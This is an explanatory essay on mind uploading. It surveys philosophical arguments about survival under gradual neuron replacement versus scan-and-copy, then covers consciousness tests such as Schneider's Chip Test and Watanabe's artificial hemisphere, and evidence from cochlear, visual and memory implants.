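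The only difference they see between instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy is where the new parts sit. A scanned copy may be across the room, but even in instantaneous replacement each device is 10 to 100 microns from its neuron, since two objects cannot occupy the same place. Someone who thinks that distance matters must either name a distance at which survival suddenly fails or say that survival fades as the distance grows. Any exact limit looks arbitrary, and fading would mean that two physically identical brains could contain different mixtures of the old person and a new one just because one brain was built further away.

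Wiley and Koene add that these tiny shifts, summed over all the neurons, come to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. This point is weaker than it sounds, because a sum over neurons is large even for a trivial movement. If a person leans one centimetre, the movements of their roughly 86 billion neurons add up to about 860,000 kilometres, but the person has moved only one centimetre. The argument about arbitrary limits does not depend on the sum.

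Wiley and Koene next vary the speed of replacement. Replacing a brain would take about 100 days at 10,000 neurons a second and about a day at a million a second. They see no reason why survival should fail at some particular speed, or fade as the speed increases, when the finished brain is the same. They conclude that slow replacement, instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy either all preserve the person or all fail to.

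This resembles the puzzle of the heap, but Wiley and Koene point out that everyone agrees a large mound of sand differs from a single grain, while the dispute here is whether the two ends of the series differ at all. They also argue from simplicity that there is no reason to believe identity is linked to replacement speed, because no measurement of the finished brain could reveal such a link.

Some people prefer gradual replacement because it never stops the brain's activity. Wiley objects that sleep, fainting and general anaesthesia interrupt waking thought, yet nobody supposes that a new person wakes up. Defenders of continuity can answer that the brain stays active during sleep, whereas scan-and-copy stops it altogether. Wiley replies that this changes the requirement from unbroken experience to unbroken neural activity, and that defenders still have to explain why the same activity would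 belong to someone else if it stopped and restarted.

### Weber's case for selective optimism

Weber argues that people can survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy, a combination that Wiley and Koene reject. Weber calls this view selective optimism. The argument starts with ordinary objects. Most people accept that an owner still has the same car if mechanics replace its worn parts over many years, but not if they discard every part in one day and build the same model from new ones. The speed of replacement therefore seems to matter for cars.

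According to Weber, speed matters because it affects "immanent causation", in which an object's earlier states cause its own later states. When a mechanic fits a new part, it joins a working whole made mostly of old parts. After a while it counts as an old part too, and helps cause the object's later states when the next part is fitted.

A simple model shows the effect. An object has 100 parts, which contribute equally to its next state, and a new part becomes an old one after three units of time. If r parts are replaced in each unit, then once the process is under way,

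share of the next state caused by old parts = 1 − 3r/100

This gives 97 percent when r is 1, 85 percent when r is 5, and 70 percent when r is 10. If all 100 parts are replaced at once, the old parts cause none of the next state. Weber concludes that the same brain continues through gradual replacement as it changes from neurons to silicon, while instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy destroy one brain and start another.

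Two procedures with identical products need not be equivalent, because history matters as well as the result. As Weber notes, a perfect duplicate of someone's future self would not be that person if it had no causal connection to them. An upload from a scan does have a causal connection to the original, because the scan determined how technicians built it. The dispute is about whether that kind of connection is enough. On what Weber calls the narrow mental view, it isn't, because a person's mental life has to continue in the same physical hardware. On the wide mental view, any causal connection will do, and the person may survive copying. Weber thinks the narrow view is arguably the standard one, but does not claim to have proved it.

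Selective optimism must also allow either a sharp speed limit or a range of speeds at which it is indeterminate whether the patient survives. Weber accepts this because the same is true of cars. Weber suggests that indeterminate survival seems impossible in one's own case because people imagine their future from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline experience. This limit on imagination may not show that indeterminate survival is impossible.

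Weber's theory is least clear about how a new part becomes an old one. The three units in the model are arbitrary. A perfect chip does the neuron's job from the moment surgeons connect it, and Weber gives no way to measure when it has become part of the brain. Engineers could therefore record exactly how fast they replaced each region and still not know whether that was too fast. Weber has shown that preferring gradual replacement is reasonable, but not how anyone could check that a patient had survived it.

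A patient would therefore have to choose without knowing whether they would survive. IEET's *Can we upload our minds?* describes the decision as a gamble on which metaphysical theory is true, even if all outward evidence suggests the copy thinks just as the original did. Its author would not bet on surviving, but says a dying person would have nothing to lose.

### What philosophers and the public think

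The 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers included the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 54.2 percent of the 1,016 respondents accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.8 percent gave another answer. These figures exclude people who skipped the question or did not know the subject well enough to answer.

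The question does not specify whether the replacement is gradual, so the result does not measure how many philosophers agree with Weber. Respondents could also answer "death" either because they think the upload would be someone else or because they think it would feel nothing. Another question in the survey concerned a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. Of the 1,575 respondents to that question, 40.1 percent chose death and 35.2 percent chose survival. A teletransported person still has a biological brain, so doubts about digital consciousness may explain part of the difference between the results for the two questions.

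Philosophers' answers depend heavily on their theories of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67 percent of those who favoured a psychological account thought people would survive teletransportation, and 22 percent thought they would die. Among supporters of a biological account, 12 percent expected survival and 70 percent expected death.

People who work on preserving brains for possible revival also disagree. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, 17 of 21 respondents said that images of traceable neural connections could convince them that a brain still held the information critical for identity and most long-term memories. But the wider group of 22 was divided over whether an emulation made from such a brain would be a genuine revival.

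Researchers have mostly asked the public about questions other than whether the same person continues. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave 1,007 people recruited online a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his neurons one by one and then copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants rated statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", and the researchers averaged the ratings into an approval score from 1 to 7.

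The average score was 4.58 among people who believed that the conscious personality ends at death, 4.21 among those who were uncertain, and 3.91 among those who believed that it survives. All three averages are fairly near the midpoint of 4. They do not measure what share of participants approved or thought the scientist had survived. In the story he wakes up, which presupposes that he survived. The story also combines gradual replacement with copying, and the researchers had the body die so that participants would not imagine two copies of the same mind.

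Earlier research summarised in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Kaj_Sotala, 2018) found that people with stronger sexual disgust were more inclined to condemn uploading, while people anxious about death were more accepting. These findings help to explain public attitudes, but neither disgust nor fear of death is evidence about whether the same person continues.

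The philosophers' majority is not much better as evidence of what would happen to Ana or Dave. No respondent had observed anything the others had missed, and their answers largely followed from disputed theories of identity. Because informed people disagree, a project could not tell patients that the question was settled. Chalmers predicted that doubts about consciousness would fade once partial uploads were common, and the same prediction applies to doubts about survival. But copies would also say that they were still themselves, so even a near-unanimous survey at that point would not show that the original people had survived.

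## Tests that rely on the subject's own introspection

Before gradual replacement, patients would want to know whether the new parts can support experience, whatever they believe about personal identity. An obvious way to find out is to try one part and see how it feels, and several researchers have turned this idea into a test. The subject either lets a chip do part of their brain's work or connects their brain to a machine, and then introspects.

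### Schneider's Chip Test

The philosopher Susan Schneider set out the Chip Test in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. As Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a brain region smaller than any that a serious theory treats as the basis of consciousness.
2. Temporarily suppress the region's activity and let a chip do its work.
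3. Ask the subject to introspect and check whether any part of their experience has gone missing.
4. If something is missing, stop. Otherwise, leave the chip in place and move on to the next region.
5. The chips pass if the whole brain is eventually silicon and the subject has never noticed a loss.

The chips have to be small because Schneider does not trust a complete upload's reports about its own experience. She worries that silicon may not support experience, and that an upload might be a "zombie", which behaves like a conscious person but feels nothing. Ordinary brains already do some sophisticated work without awareness, such as steering a car on a familiar road, and a silicon brain might do all its work that way. But if surgeons replace only a little of the brain at a time, Schneider expects any loss of experience to be partial at first, so the subject can notice it while most of the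 original brain remains.

The test resembles the switch in Chalmers's dancing qualia argument, except that nobody knows the result in advance. Chalmers's two circuits match exactly, so the subject is bound to report that nothing changed. Schneider thinks real chips would always differ from neurons at a fine scale, so the subject might notice a change.

In their 2018 book chapter *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik expect that a loss of conscious experience would be noticeable. Some brain injuries remove part of a patient's conscious experience, and the patient's reports or odd behaviour reveal the loss. If silicon could not support experience, a silicon part would presumably send other brain areas similar signs of a defect. Chalmers could still be right that functional duplicates have the same experiences, because a silicon brain would not be a functional duplicate.

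### Passes, failures and sham chips

Schneider treats a pass as sufficient evidence that the chips support experience, but not as necessary, because a suitable chip could fail through a faulty connection or because engineers had left out some feature of the original tissue. Schneider and Mandik would start to blame the material only after years of failed attempts, and they add that even then the science might have fallen short. Schneider goes further in *Artificial You*, a recorded talk that shares its title with her book. She imagines chip designers giving up after ten years of trying every material they have, and calls this strong evidence that machines made from those materials are not conscious.

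Unless minds act on brains from outside physics, a subject whose brain tissue has been replaced by a chip can report a loss of conscious experience only if the chip affects the rest of the brain differently from the original tissue. Engineers could look for the physical difference behind any such report and perhaps correct it.

Passing the test is also limited evidence. In a 2016 reply to Schwitzgebel on his blog, Schneider says that the chips tested must have the same material and design as those in the machine being assessed. She adds that a machine made of chips that pass may still lack the right organisation for experience. The second point matters less for gradual replacement, because a complete Chip Test ends with a whole silicon brain. But a scan-and-copy upload would probably run on ordinary computers, and a pass by implantable chips would be weak evidence about those.

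Another problem, raised by a commenter on the same post, is that a chip might have experience that doesn't join up with the subject's, as a piece of a friend's brain might. The subject would then notice a gap and the chip would fail the test, even though its material can support experience. Schwitzgebel agreed that this seemed right but did not think it ruined the test.

In her reply, Schneider also discusses "sham qualia chips", which would falsely indicate to subjects that they still had experience. She expects that fooling someone about their visual experience would be so hard that engineers would have to build such a chip deliberately and at great expense. People would therefore know about the deception, unless they lived in what she calls a "zombie dictatorship". She suggests, half in jest, that regulators might approve sham chips if nothing better existed, to spare patients from missing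 what they had lost. Schwitzgebel answered that he was not sure a sham chip would be any harder to make than a genuine one.

### Why a faithful chip could mislead the subject

Udell and Schwitzgebel set aside deliberate shams and argue that honest engineering could have the same result. They call the original person r0, the person after one replacement r1, and so on up to rn, whose whole brain is silicon. With a hundred equal replacements, r99 has 1 percent of the original tissue and r100 has none. Schneider proposed the test because she doubts r100's claim to be conscious. She therefore needs a reason to believe r1, r50 and r99 when they make the same claim.

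If introspection is infallible because a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, then an unconscious r100 is not introspecting when it reports feeling thirsty. But r99's brain is almost the same as r100's, so the process that produces r100's reports may also produce r99's. A sceptic would need a reason to think the subject was still introspecting at the stages where experience was most likely to disappear.

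Other philosophers think that introspection is an ordinary way of gathering information and can go wrong. If so, r100 and earlier subjects might introspect and wrongly conclude that they are conscious. Replacing the brain gradually does not prevent this, since people sometimes overlook a gradual change more easily than a sudden one. The reports would be more trustworthy if any loss of consciousness were sure to happen early, while the subject's brain was still mostly biological, but Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume that.

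Their toy example, an earlier version of Schwitzgebel's introspection module, shows how a subject could wrongly conclude that an experience remains after the first chip is installed. The module sends queries to several regions, including region B, where the feeling of thirst normally arises. Surgeons suppress B magnetically and a chip takes over its function. The module still gets its usual response, so the subject concludes after careful reflection that they still feel thirsty.

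A chip that replaces a brain region could mislead the subject's introspection even if nobody designed it to. The region's reply to the brain's introspection module is one of its outputs, so engineers who copy the outputs faithfully will copy the reply as well. If surgeons replace the module itself, the subject may not be introspecting at all.

Schneider and Mandik could reply that a chip without experience couldn't send the right signals. They may be right, but then a good enough electrical recording of the chip's outputs could also reveal the fault, and the subject's introspection would add nothing.

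### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel conclude that the Chip Test has an "audience problem", an objection Schwitzgebel later also raised against the fading qualia argument. People who already think a silicon brain would be conscious don't need the test, and those who doubt it because they think a machine could behave convincingly without experience have the same reason to doubt the subjects' reports.

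The test could still be useful to someone whose doubts are about organisation. After a one-step upload, investigators might check only speech and behaviour, which a program could produce with an internal structure quite unlike a brain's. The Chip Test also checks connections deep inside the brain, because each new chip has to exchange the right signals with the tissue around it. Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that supporters of integrated information theory might use the test this way. These supporters would still have to look inside each chip.

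A report of "no change" is also mildly reassuring to someone who thinks that a loss of experience would probably disturb a region's outputs. How reassuring it is depends on how often a loss would go unreported.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* describes research that treats consciousness tests rather like medical tests, with measurable sensitivity and specificity. A test that works in ordinary adults becomes less reliable as the subjects become less like them, but even a weak test can justify some change in confidence. This gives Schneider a partial answer to the argument about r99, because investigators could trust r1's report a good deal, r50's less and r99's hardly at all. This answer doesn't solve the problem of region B, where the mistake happens at r1.

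Schneider's later work relies less on the Chip Test. Her chapter *How to Catch an AI Zombie* presents it alongside a conversation test and a measure based on integrated information theory. Her *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* (2025) recommends a toolkit of tests that includes Spectral Phi, a new measure whose main author is Mark Bailey. It does not mention the Chip Test or answer the audience problem. Schneider also writes there that experience in nonbiological materials depends on physical details, including particular quantum effects. If so, engineers would learn more by measuring the physics of a chip than by questioning the person who has it.

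### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

In a test proposed by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, the subject would share a visual field with the machine. According to his group's page at the University of Tokyo, neither outside observation nor measurement of internal mechanisms can show that a machine is conscious. Watanabe (2024), in *Creating Conscious Machines*, therefore proposes "seeing for ourselves" by connecting the machine to a human brain.

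Watanabe's proposal relies on how the brain divides up vision. Each hemisphere processes what lies on the opposite side of the point where a person is looking. Bundles of fibres connect the hemispheres, and the person sees one continuous scene. In the test, an artificial hemisphere would replace one of the subject's own, say the right one, and process the left half of the scene. If the subject saw both halves, Watanabe would conclude that a stream of visual consciousness had arisen in the machine.

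Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* (2022) explains how he would build the link. Researchers would reconstruct the wiring of a dead person's brain from electron microscope images, copy it in a simulated network of spiking neurons, and train the network on a lifetime's worth of video. Surgeons would cut the fibres between the subject's hemispheres and insert a thin chip with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would help the cut fibres grow onto the chip, which could then read from and write to them.

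Watanabe later extended the test into a method of uploading, which remains theoretical. Each biological hemisphere would be paired with an artificial one, and the person's memories would gradually transfer to the artificial side. When the biological hemispheres died, engineers would connect the two artificial ones. In 2022 he thought the hardware might be ready in about ten years, but that getting the network to behave like a mammal's brain would be harder.

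Watanabe's reasoning relies on the fibres between the early visual areas of the two hemispheres, which mostly link the parts that handle a narrow strip down the middle of the scene. The left hemisphere therefore doesn't receive a detailed copy of everything on the left. If the subject still experienced that side in detail, that would suggest some of the experience was happening in the machine. *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014) presents the test as a way to compare hypotheses about consciousness, by building each candidate mechanism into the artificial hemisphere and asking whether the subject then sees the half of the scene that hemisphere handles.

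### One stream of consciousness or two

Watanabe took the idea from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres to control severe epilepsy. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry and his colleagues began their human studies with one patient, known as W.J., who had the operation in 1962.

Closer To Truth's *phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes one of Sperry's experiments. A patient looks at a fixed point between two screens. The word "key" appears on the left and "ring" on the right for a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to move her eyes. When the experimenter asks what she saw, she answers "ring", because in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. But if she searches with her left hand among objects she can't see, she picks out a key. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness.

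Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two split-brain patients and got different results from earlier studies. Both patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and roughly where, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but left one conscious person. Volz and colleagues replied in 2018 that the hemispheres might exchange simple information through the body. For example, one hemisphere might start a small movement that the other could detect, so a patient could answer correctly without having a single stream of consciousness.

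The philosopher Tim Bayne has instead suggested that a split-brain patient has only one stream of consciousness at a time, which switches between the hemispheres. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in a split brain. Split-brain experiments cannot easily decide between these views, because patients' answers show which information can influence speech or hand movements, and the same answers are consistent with each view.

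Watanabe's test depends on Sperry's interpretation, which Research Features treats as proved, although it has not been. If an isolated hemisphere can support its own stream of consciousness, an artificial one might do so too, and its stream might merge with that of the biological hemisphere. If Pinto and colleagues are right, something other than the cut fibres, perhaps deeper brain structures, keeps consciousness unified. An artificial hemisphere might then supply information to a stream that occurs entirely in the biological tissue.

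The "key" experiment also shows that failing Watanabe's test would prove little. On Sperry's interpretation, the right hemisphere consciously sees the word "key" while the patient says only "ring". Likewise, if the link between the hemispheres were too poor, an artificial hemisphere could be conscious while the subject said that the left side of the scene was missing.

### Twins who share a neural bridge

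Split-brain patients show what happens when surgeons cut connections inside one brain, while a few twins joined at the head have connections between their two brains. The best-known are Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006. A bridge of tissue links one twin's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the other's.

Susan Dominus described the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan in a 2011 article for the New York Times Magazine, *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and when Krista ate it, Tatiana sometimes tried to scrape it off her own tongue. When the twins were two, doctors covered Krista's eyes and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana's. Electrodes on Krista's scalp recorded a strong response over her visual areas, and the test also worked when the twins' roles were swapped. The doctors did not publish the results, and some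 neuroscientists thought the method was too imprecise to show what either girl perceived.

This is good evidence that signals cross the bridge, and reasonable evidence that they affect what each twin tastes. But it comes from one pair, and it doesn't show whether Tatiana shared Krista's experience of the ketchup or had her own, caused by signals from Krista's brain. The twins' brains also developed while connected, so they had years to adapt to each other's signals, unlike the brain of an adult with a new implant.

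*When Two Become One*, a paper on the ethics of linking brains, defines a "mind merger" as the combination of originally separate minds into a unified one. The Hogan twins are not a clear case under this definition, because they have been connected since before birth and people who know them treat them as two individuals. Their case also cannot show how a link to an unconscious partner would feel, because nobody doubts that both twins are conscious.

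### Bridging two adult brains

Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, imagines connecting the brains of two adults, A and B. Surgeons would branch every fibre tract that links A's temporal lobes to the rest of A's brain, and run the branches to the matching places in B's prefrontal lobes. They would also have to reproduce many of the connections with the thalamus that may bind separate contents into one experience. B might then experience some of what A was experiencing. If this worked between two people, researchers could replace A with an emulation and ask B what it was like.

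Real brain-to-brain links are far simpler. In a 2019 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, five groups of three people played a game like Tetris. Two players in each group could see the whole screen and decided whether to rotate a falling block. Scalp electrodes detected their decisions, and magnetic pulses then produced a flash of light in the vision of the third player, who could not see where the block had to land. The groups made the right move about 81 percent of the time. The flash the third player experienced came from their own visual cortex and would have felt the same if a coin toss had triggered the pulse.

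A richer link could make the question harder to answer. According to *Mine or Yours?* (2026), Hirstein expected B to have A's experience and still recognise that it was not B's own. The paper reports a rough analogue in which one language model received a partner model's priority, either in a signed text message or through a direct link between the models' internal memories. When the priority came in a message, the receiving model always attributed it to the partner. When it came through the direct link, and the two memories had equal weight, roughly half of the receiving model's answers presented the partner's priority as the one the receiving model had been given at the start. A language model isn't a brain, but the result illustrates how information that enters a system's internal states directly may arrive without any sign of its source. A person at the end of a link might therefore be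 unable to tell whose experience they were describing.

### Expanding experience with a quantum computer

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose a link to test their conjecture that experience arises whenever a quantum superposition forms, that is, when a physical system enters a combination of several definite states at once. Entangled parts of a system have a joint state that can't be fully described one part at a time. Neven and colleagues think that this explains why experience is unified, and that the size of the entangled system limits how rich the experience can be.

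In the "expansion protocol", researchers would entangle part of a person's brain with the qubits of a quantum computer. If the state of the brain part has N dimensions and the state of the chip has M, the joint state has N × M. For example, a three-qubit state has 2³ = 8 dimensions and a two-qubit state has 2² = 4, so their joint state has 32. If the conjecture is right, the person should have a richer experience that takes more information to describe. The researchers could also check whether the feelings the person reports correlate with the measured states of the qubits.

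Nobody can yet build such a link, because current brain implants do not carry entanglement and nobody knows which parts of a neuron, if any, could act as qubits. Neven and colleagues suggest starting with simpler experiments. In one, they would connect two qubits to a piece of biological material, such as a protein or a nerve cell, but not to each other. If the qubits became entangled through the material, the material must have quantum properties of its own.

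Neven and colleagues also want to repeat a 2018 experiment in lab-grown brain tissue and fruit flies. In the original, Li and colleagues anaesthetised 80 mice with four isotopes of xenon, using 20 mice for each. The two isotopes whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, were about 30 percent less potent than the two without. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, so the difference would be surprising if it held up. But Li and colleagues measured whether the mice could right themselves when they were on their backs, which is not a direct measure of experience. A confirmed result would suggest that nuclear spin affects how nervous systems respond to xenon, but it would not come close to showing that superpositions create experience.

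Even a successful expansion protocol would be hard to interpret. The link might change how the subject's neurons fire, and that change might produce a richer experience without superposition playing any part. Researchers could compare it with a link that carried ordinary signals without entanglement. If subjects who didn't know which link was active reported richer experience only with entanglement, this would be striking evidence that entanglement matters to experience, but it wouldn't show whether any of the experience was happening in the computer.

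### The machine's experience or its signals

Each of these links faces a version of the problem with region B. In Watanabe's test, the subject uses a biological left hemisphere to describe the left side of a scene, and that hemisphere receives information about the left side through the interface. If two artificial hemispheres sent identical signals through the interface, but only one was conscious, the biological hemisphere would be in the same state in both cases and the subject would say the same thing. The test therefore can't compare candidate mechanisms of consciousness in the way Watanabe hopes. The subject's reports would differ only if the mechanisms sent different signals, and those signals alone could explain the difference.

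Watanabe could reply that the subject is the whole joined system, not just its biological half, and would therefore experience the left side directly, without inferring it from signals. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) makes a similar distinction. An investigator can study another system by connecting measuring equipment to their own brain and remain the same self, but to know its consciousness at first hand, they must fuse with it and become a different self.

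A fused subject who really did experience both halves would be in the best position to know it. But part of the subject is a machine, and the test was supposed to find out whether the machine contributes any experience. An outside observer who doubts a complete upload's report has similar grounds to doubt the fused subject's.

Disconnecting the machine would not help much. The biological hemisphere might then remember a complete scene, but the signals it had received could have created that memory even if the machine had experienced nothing. Schwitzgebel's story about a company called I,Brain describes a similar case, in which a customer's biological brain might mistake records from an unconscious robot for memories of conscious life. In her 2016 reply, Schneider agreed that nobody should trust a test of that kind.

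A control experiment could show how much a report depends on the machine. Researchers would record everything the artificial hemisphere sent through the interface while a picture flashed on the left. Later, they would switch the hemisphere off and replay the recording. If the subject again described a vivid picture on the left, the signals alone could explain the report, and the subject's earlier descriptions would lose most of their value as evidence of experience in the machine. If the subject no longer reported the picture, the researchers would know that the report required something that responded to signals from the subject's own brain, but not that it had to be conscious.

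## Evidence from brain implants and from patients who misjudge their experience

Nobody has built Watanabe's artificial hemisphere, but more than a million people have an implant that sends artificial signals into their nervous system, and they can describe what it is like. How relevant their reports are to gradual replacement depends on what the implant does. Some devices feed signals into living tissue, and others modulate existing activity there. Only a device that took over from tissue that may itself generate experience would test whether artificial parts can support experience.

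### Hearing through an implant

A cochlear implant replaces the function of the hair cells in the inner ear, which turn vibrations into nerve signals. A processor behind the ear splits sound into frequency bands, and up to about two dozen electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve based on the sound in each band. With an implant, most adults who went deaf after learning to speak can eventually follow conversation in a quiet room, although music and noisy places remain difficult.

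New users of cochlear implants often say that voices sound robotic or squeaky, and many find them more natural after some months. It is hard to tell how closely the sound resembles ordinary hearing, because most users can only compare it with memories that may be decades old. Dorman and colleagues (2017), in *The Sound Quality of Cochlear Implants*, avoided this problem by recruiting people with an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other. Eight listeners heard ordinary speech through the implant and altered speech in the hearing ear, then rated how well the two matched from 0 to 10. The buzzing electronic simulations that researchers often use had median ratings below 3, while the highest-rated version of muffled natural speech had a median of 5.5. In a second experiment, three young listeners gave a 10 to some recordings that the researchers had both filtered and blurred.

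A patient halfway through gradual replacement, with natural tissue on one side and artificial parts on the other, may not be able to make the same comparison. These listeners could hear a difference because their two ears sent different signals to the brain. The implant also replaces cells that few theorists think generate experience, since people whose hair cells no longer work can still imagine music or have tinnitus. Cochlear implants are excellent evidence that a living brain can have rich auditory experience when electronics supply its input, but they don't show that electronics could have the experience.

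### Prostheses for sight

Retinal implants do a similar job in the eye. Cortical implants bypass the eye and optic nerve and turn a camera's images into electrical pulses in the visual cortex at the back of the brain. The patient then sees spots of light called phosphenes. The table draws on *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Its information on the third patient with the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP) comes from *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026).

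| Device | Location | Electrodes | People in trials | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMA | Under the retina | 378 light-powered pixels | 38 | Average gain of 25.5 letters on an eye chart after a year |
| Orion | Surface of the visual cortex | 60 | 6 | Better object identification and motion detection, over up to six years |
| CORTIVIS | Inside the visual cortex | 96 or 100 | 4 | Some letters recognised, objects located |
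| ICVP | Inside the visual cortex | 400, 512 and 544 | 3 | Crude vision that helps with some visually guided tasks |
| Neuralink's Blindsight | Inside the visual cortex | High count planned | None yet | Tests in monkeys only |

PRIMA is the most advanced of these. Its current owner, Science Corporation, received approval in July 2026 to sell a sight-restoring implant in Europe, according to *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026). Cortical implants give much poorer vision. The ICVP's developers compare it to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander, and Laws reports that the device cannot show patients their loved ones' faces or replace a cane.

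Neuralink had not announced a human implant of Blindsight by early December 2026. *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (Delgado, 2026) reports that Elon Musk announced the first was close. Zhou and colleagues report that in the monkey tests, stimulation made the animals look towards a virtual target in more than two-thirds of trials. This suggests that the monkeys saw something there, but an eye movement is weaker evidence of experience than a person's description.

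The most detailed human description comes from a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) reports what she saw over six months with an array less than 4 millimetres wide in her right visual cortex. Stimulation through 88 of the 96 electrodes produced phosphenes, mostly small white points. Using up to 16 electrodes at once, the researchers could make her see lines and a few letters, such as i, L, C, V and O. The effects were hard to predict. For example, two electrodes together usually produced one larger spot instead of two, and one pattern looked to her like an L when the researchers hadn't expected it to.

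Like many blind people, the woman also saw phosphenes when nobody was stimulating her brain, and she needed two months of almost daily sessions to learn to distinguish these reliably from the ones caused by stimulation. The researchers then gave her 1,000 real stimulations mixed with 500 sham trials, playing the same tone each time. She reported a phosphene on 947 of the real trials and 23 of the shams, so each report multiplied the odds that current had flowed by about 21 (0.947 divided by 0.046). Fernández and colleagues could calculate this because they had their own record of when they switched on the current. Nobody has a comparable record of when a patient is having an experience, so researchers can't calibrate reports of "no change" after a brain replacement in this way.

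Activity near the electrodes did not reliably indicate whether she saw a phosphene. In one run, ten identical bursts of current through the same electrode made nearby neurons fire more, but she saw a phosphene only on the last four. Across all the stimulations that increased firing, she reported no phosphene about a quarter of the time. A burst of firing in one patch of visual cortex does not guarantee an experience of light, so engineers could not verify such an experience by checking that the local neurons, or chips in their place, had become active.

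Gidon and colleagues suggested that directly controlling more and more neurons might weaken a patient's vision, if experience requires neurons to influence one another. In this woman, using more electrodes made the phosphenes brighter and larger. This is only slight evidence against the suggestion, because sixteen electrodes control a tiny share of the visual cortex and do not stop its neurons from interacting.

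Researchers can learn where the spots appear more easily than what these experiences are like. The 2026 review *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* reports that people with retinal implants have described "flickering lights" and "Eiffel Tower lights", and that they learn over time what each kind of flash means. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, write that researchers have only limited insight into the experiences that cortical implants produce. Their computer model of the primary visual cortex predicts the location, size, brightness and shape of the phosphenes that patients report. But these predictions rest on the assumption that a living cortex turns the stimulation into experience, so the model's success is not evidence for or against a simulated cortex doing the same.

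### A patient who was right about his sight

*The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes another patient in the same Spanish trial, a 65-year-old man who had lost all perception of light more than three years earlier, after damage to both optic nerves. Two days after surgeons implanted an array in his visual cortex, he said he could see lights and movement in front of him. The researchers at first doubted this. They knew that implants can temporarily increase spontaneous phosphenes, so they explained this to him and tried to reassure him.

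The man insisted that he could see people moving. A researcher then held their arms in various positions, and the man described each one correctly. Later tests, with the array switched off, confirmed that some of his natural sight had returned. Six months after the operation, his visual acuity with both eyes was 23 times better than before the implant, and 18 months after surgeons removed the array it was still 11 times better. This is a single case, and the cause of the recovery is uncertain.

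The patient understood his experience better than the experts did, which supports Chalmers's view that rational people are usually reliable about their own experience. But the researchers could confirm his report only because sight had changed what he could do. If a replacement changed experience but left every ability intact, researchers could not confirm the change with a test like the one using arm positions.

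All of these devices feed signals into the visual cortex rather than replace it. Zhou and colleagues note that a cortical implant works only if the visual cortex is still functional. The 2026 review *Advances in neuroprostheses* likewise excludes patients whose blindness comes from injury to the cortex, the people a true replacement would help.

### Memory prostheses

Memory prostheses come closer to copying what brain tissue does. A team led by Robert Hampson at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center worked with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at an image and, after a short delay, picked it out of a group, according to the center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). The researchers recorded neurons in the hippocampus, which helps form new memories, and built a mathematical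 model of the firing patterns that went with correct answers. They then stimulated each patient's hippocampus with that patient's own patterns.

Performance in this task improved by 37 percent over baseline. It improved by 35 percent in a second test, in which patients had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. Hampson said the method boosts a patient's own memory rather than replacing it.

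Later results were less clear. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to strengthen 14 patients' memory for specific kinds of content. For each patient, they derived one fixed pattern for each of five categories (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles). When they used the pattern that matched the image, memory improved significantly in 9 of 67 combinations of patient and category, and got worse in 5. Across all categories, three patients improved and four got worse. Patterns for the wrong category also improved memory in 7 combinations and worsened it in 9.

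With so many comparisons, about three would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Each combination also had only about seven trials with the matching pattern. Roeder and colleagues put their statistical power at about 10 percent, so they would miss most real effects of the size they were looking for. The most encouraging result was that five of the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain improved in at least one category. The study gives reasonable evidence that patterned stimulation can alter memory, but little evidence that the stimulation wrote specific content into anyone's brain. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still base the case for the original model-driven method on eight patients and say that researchers have yet to establish how widely the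 effect holds.

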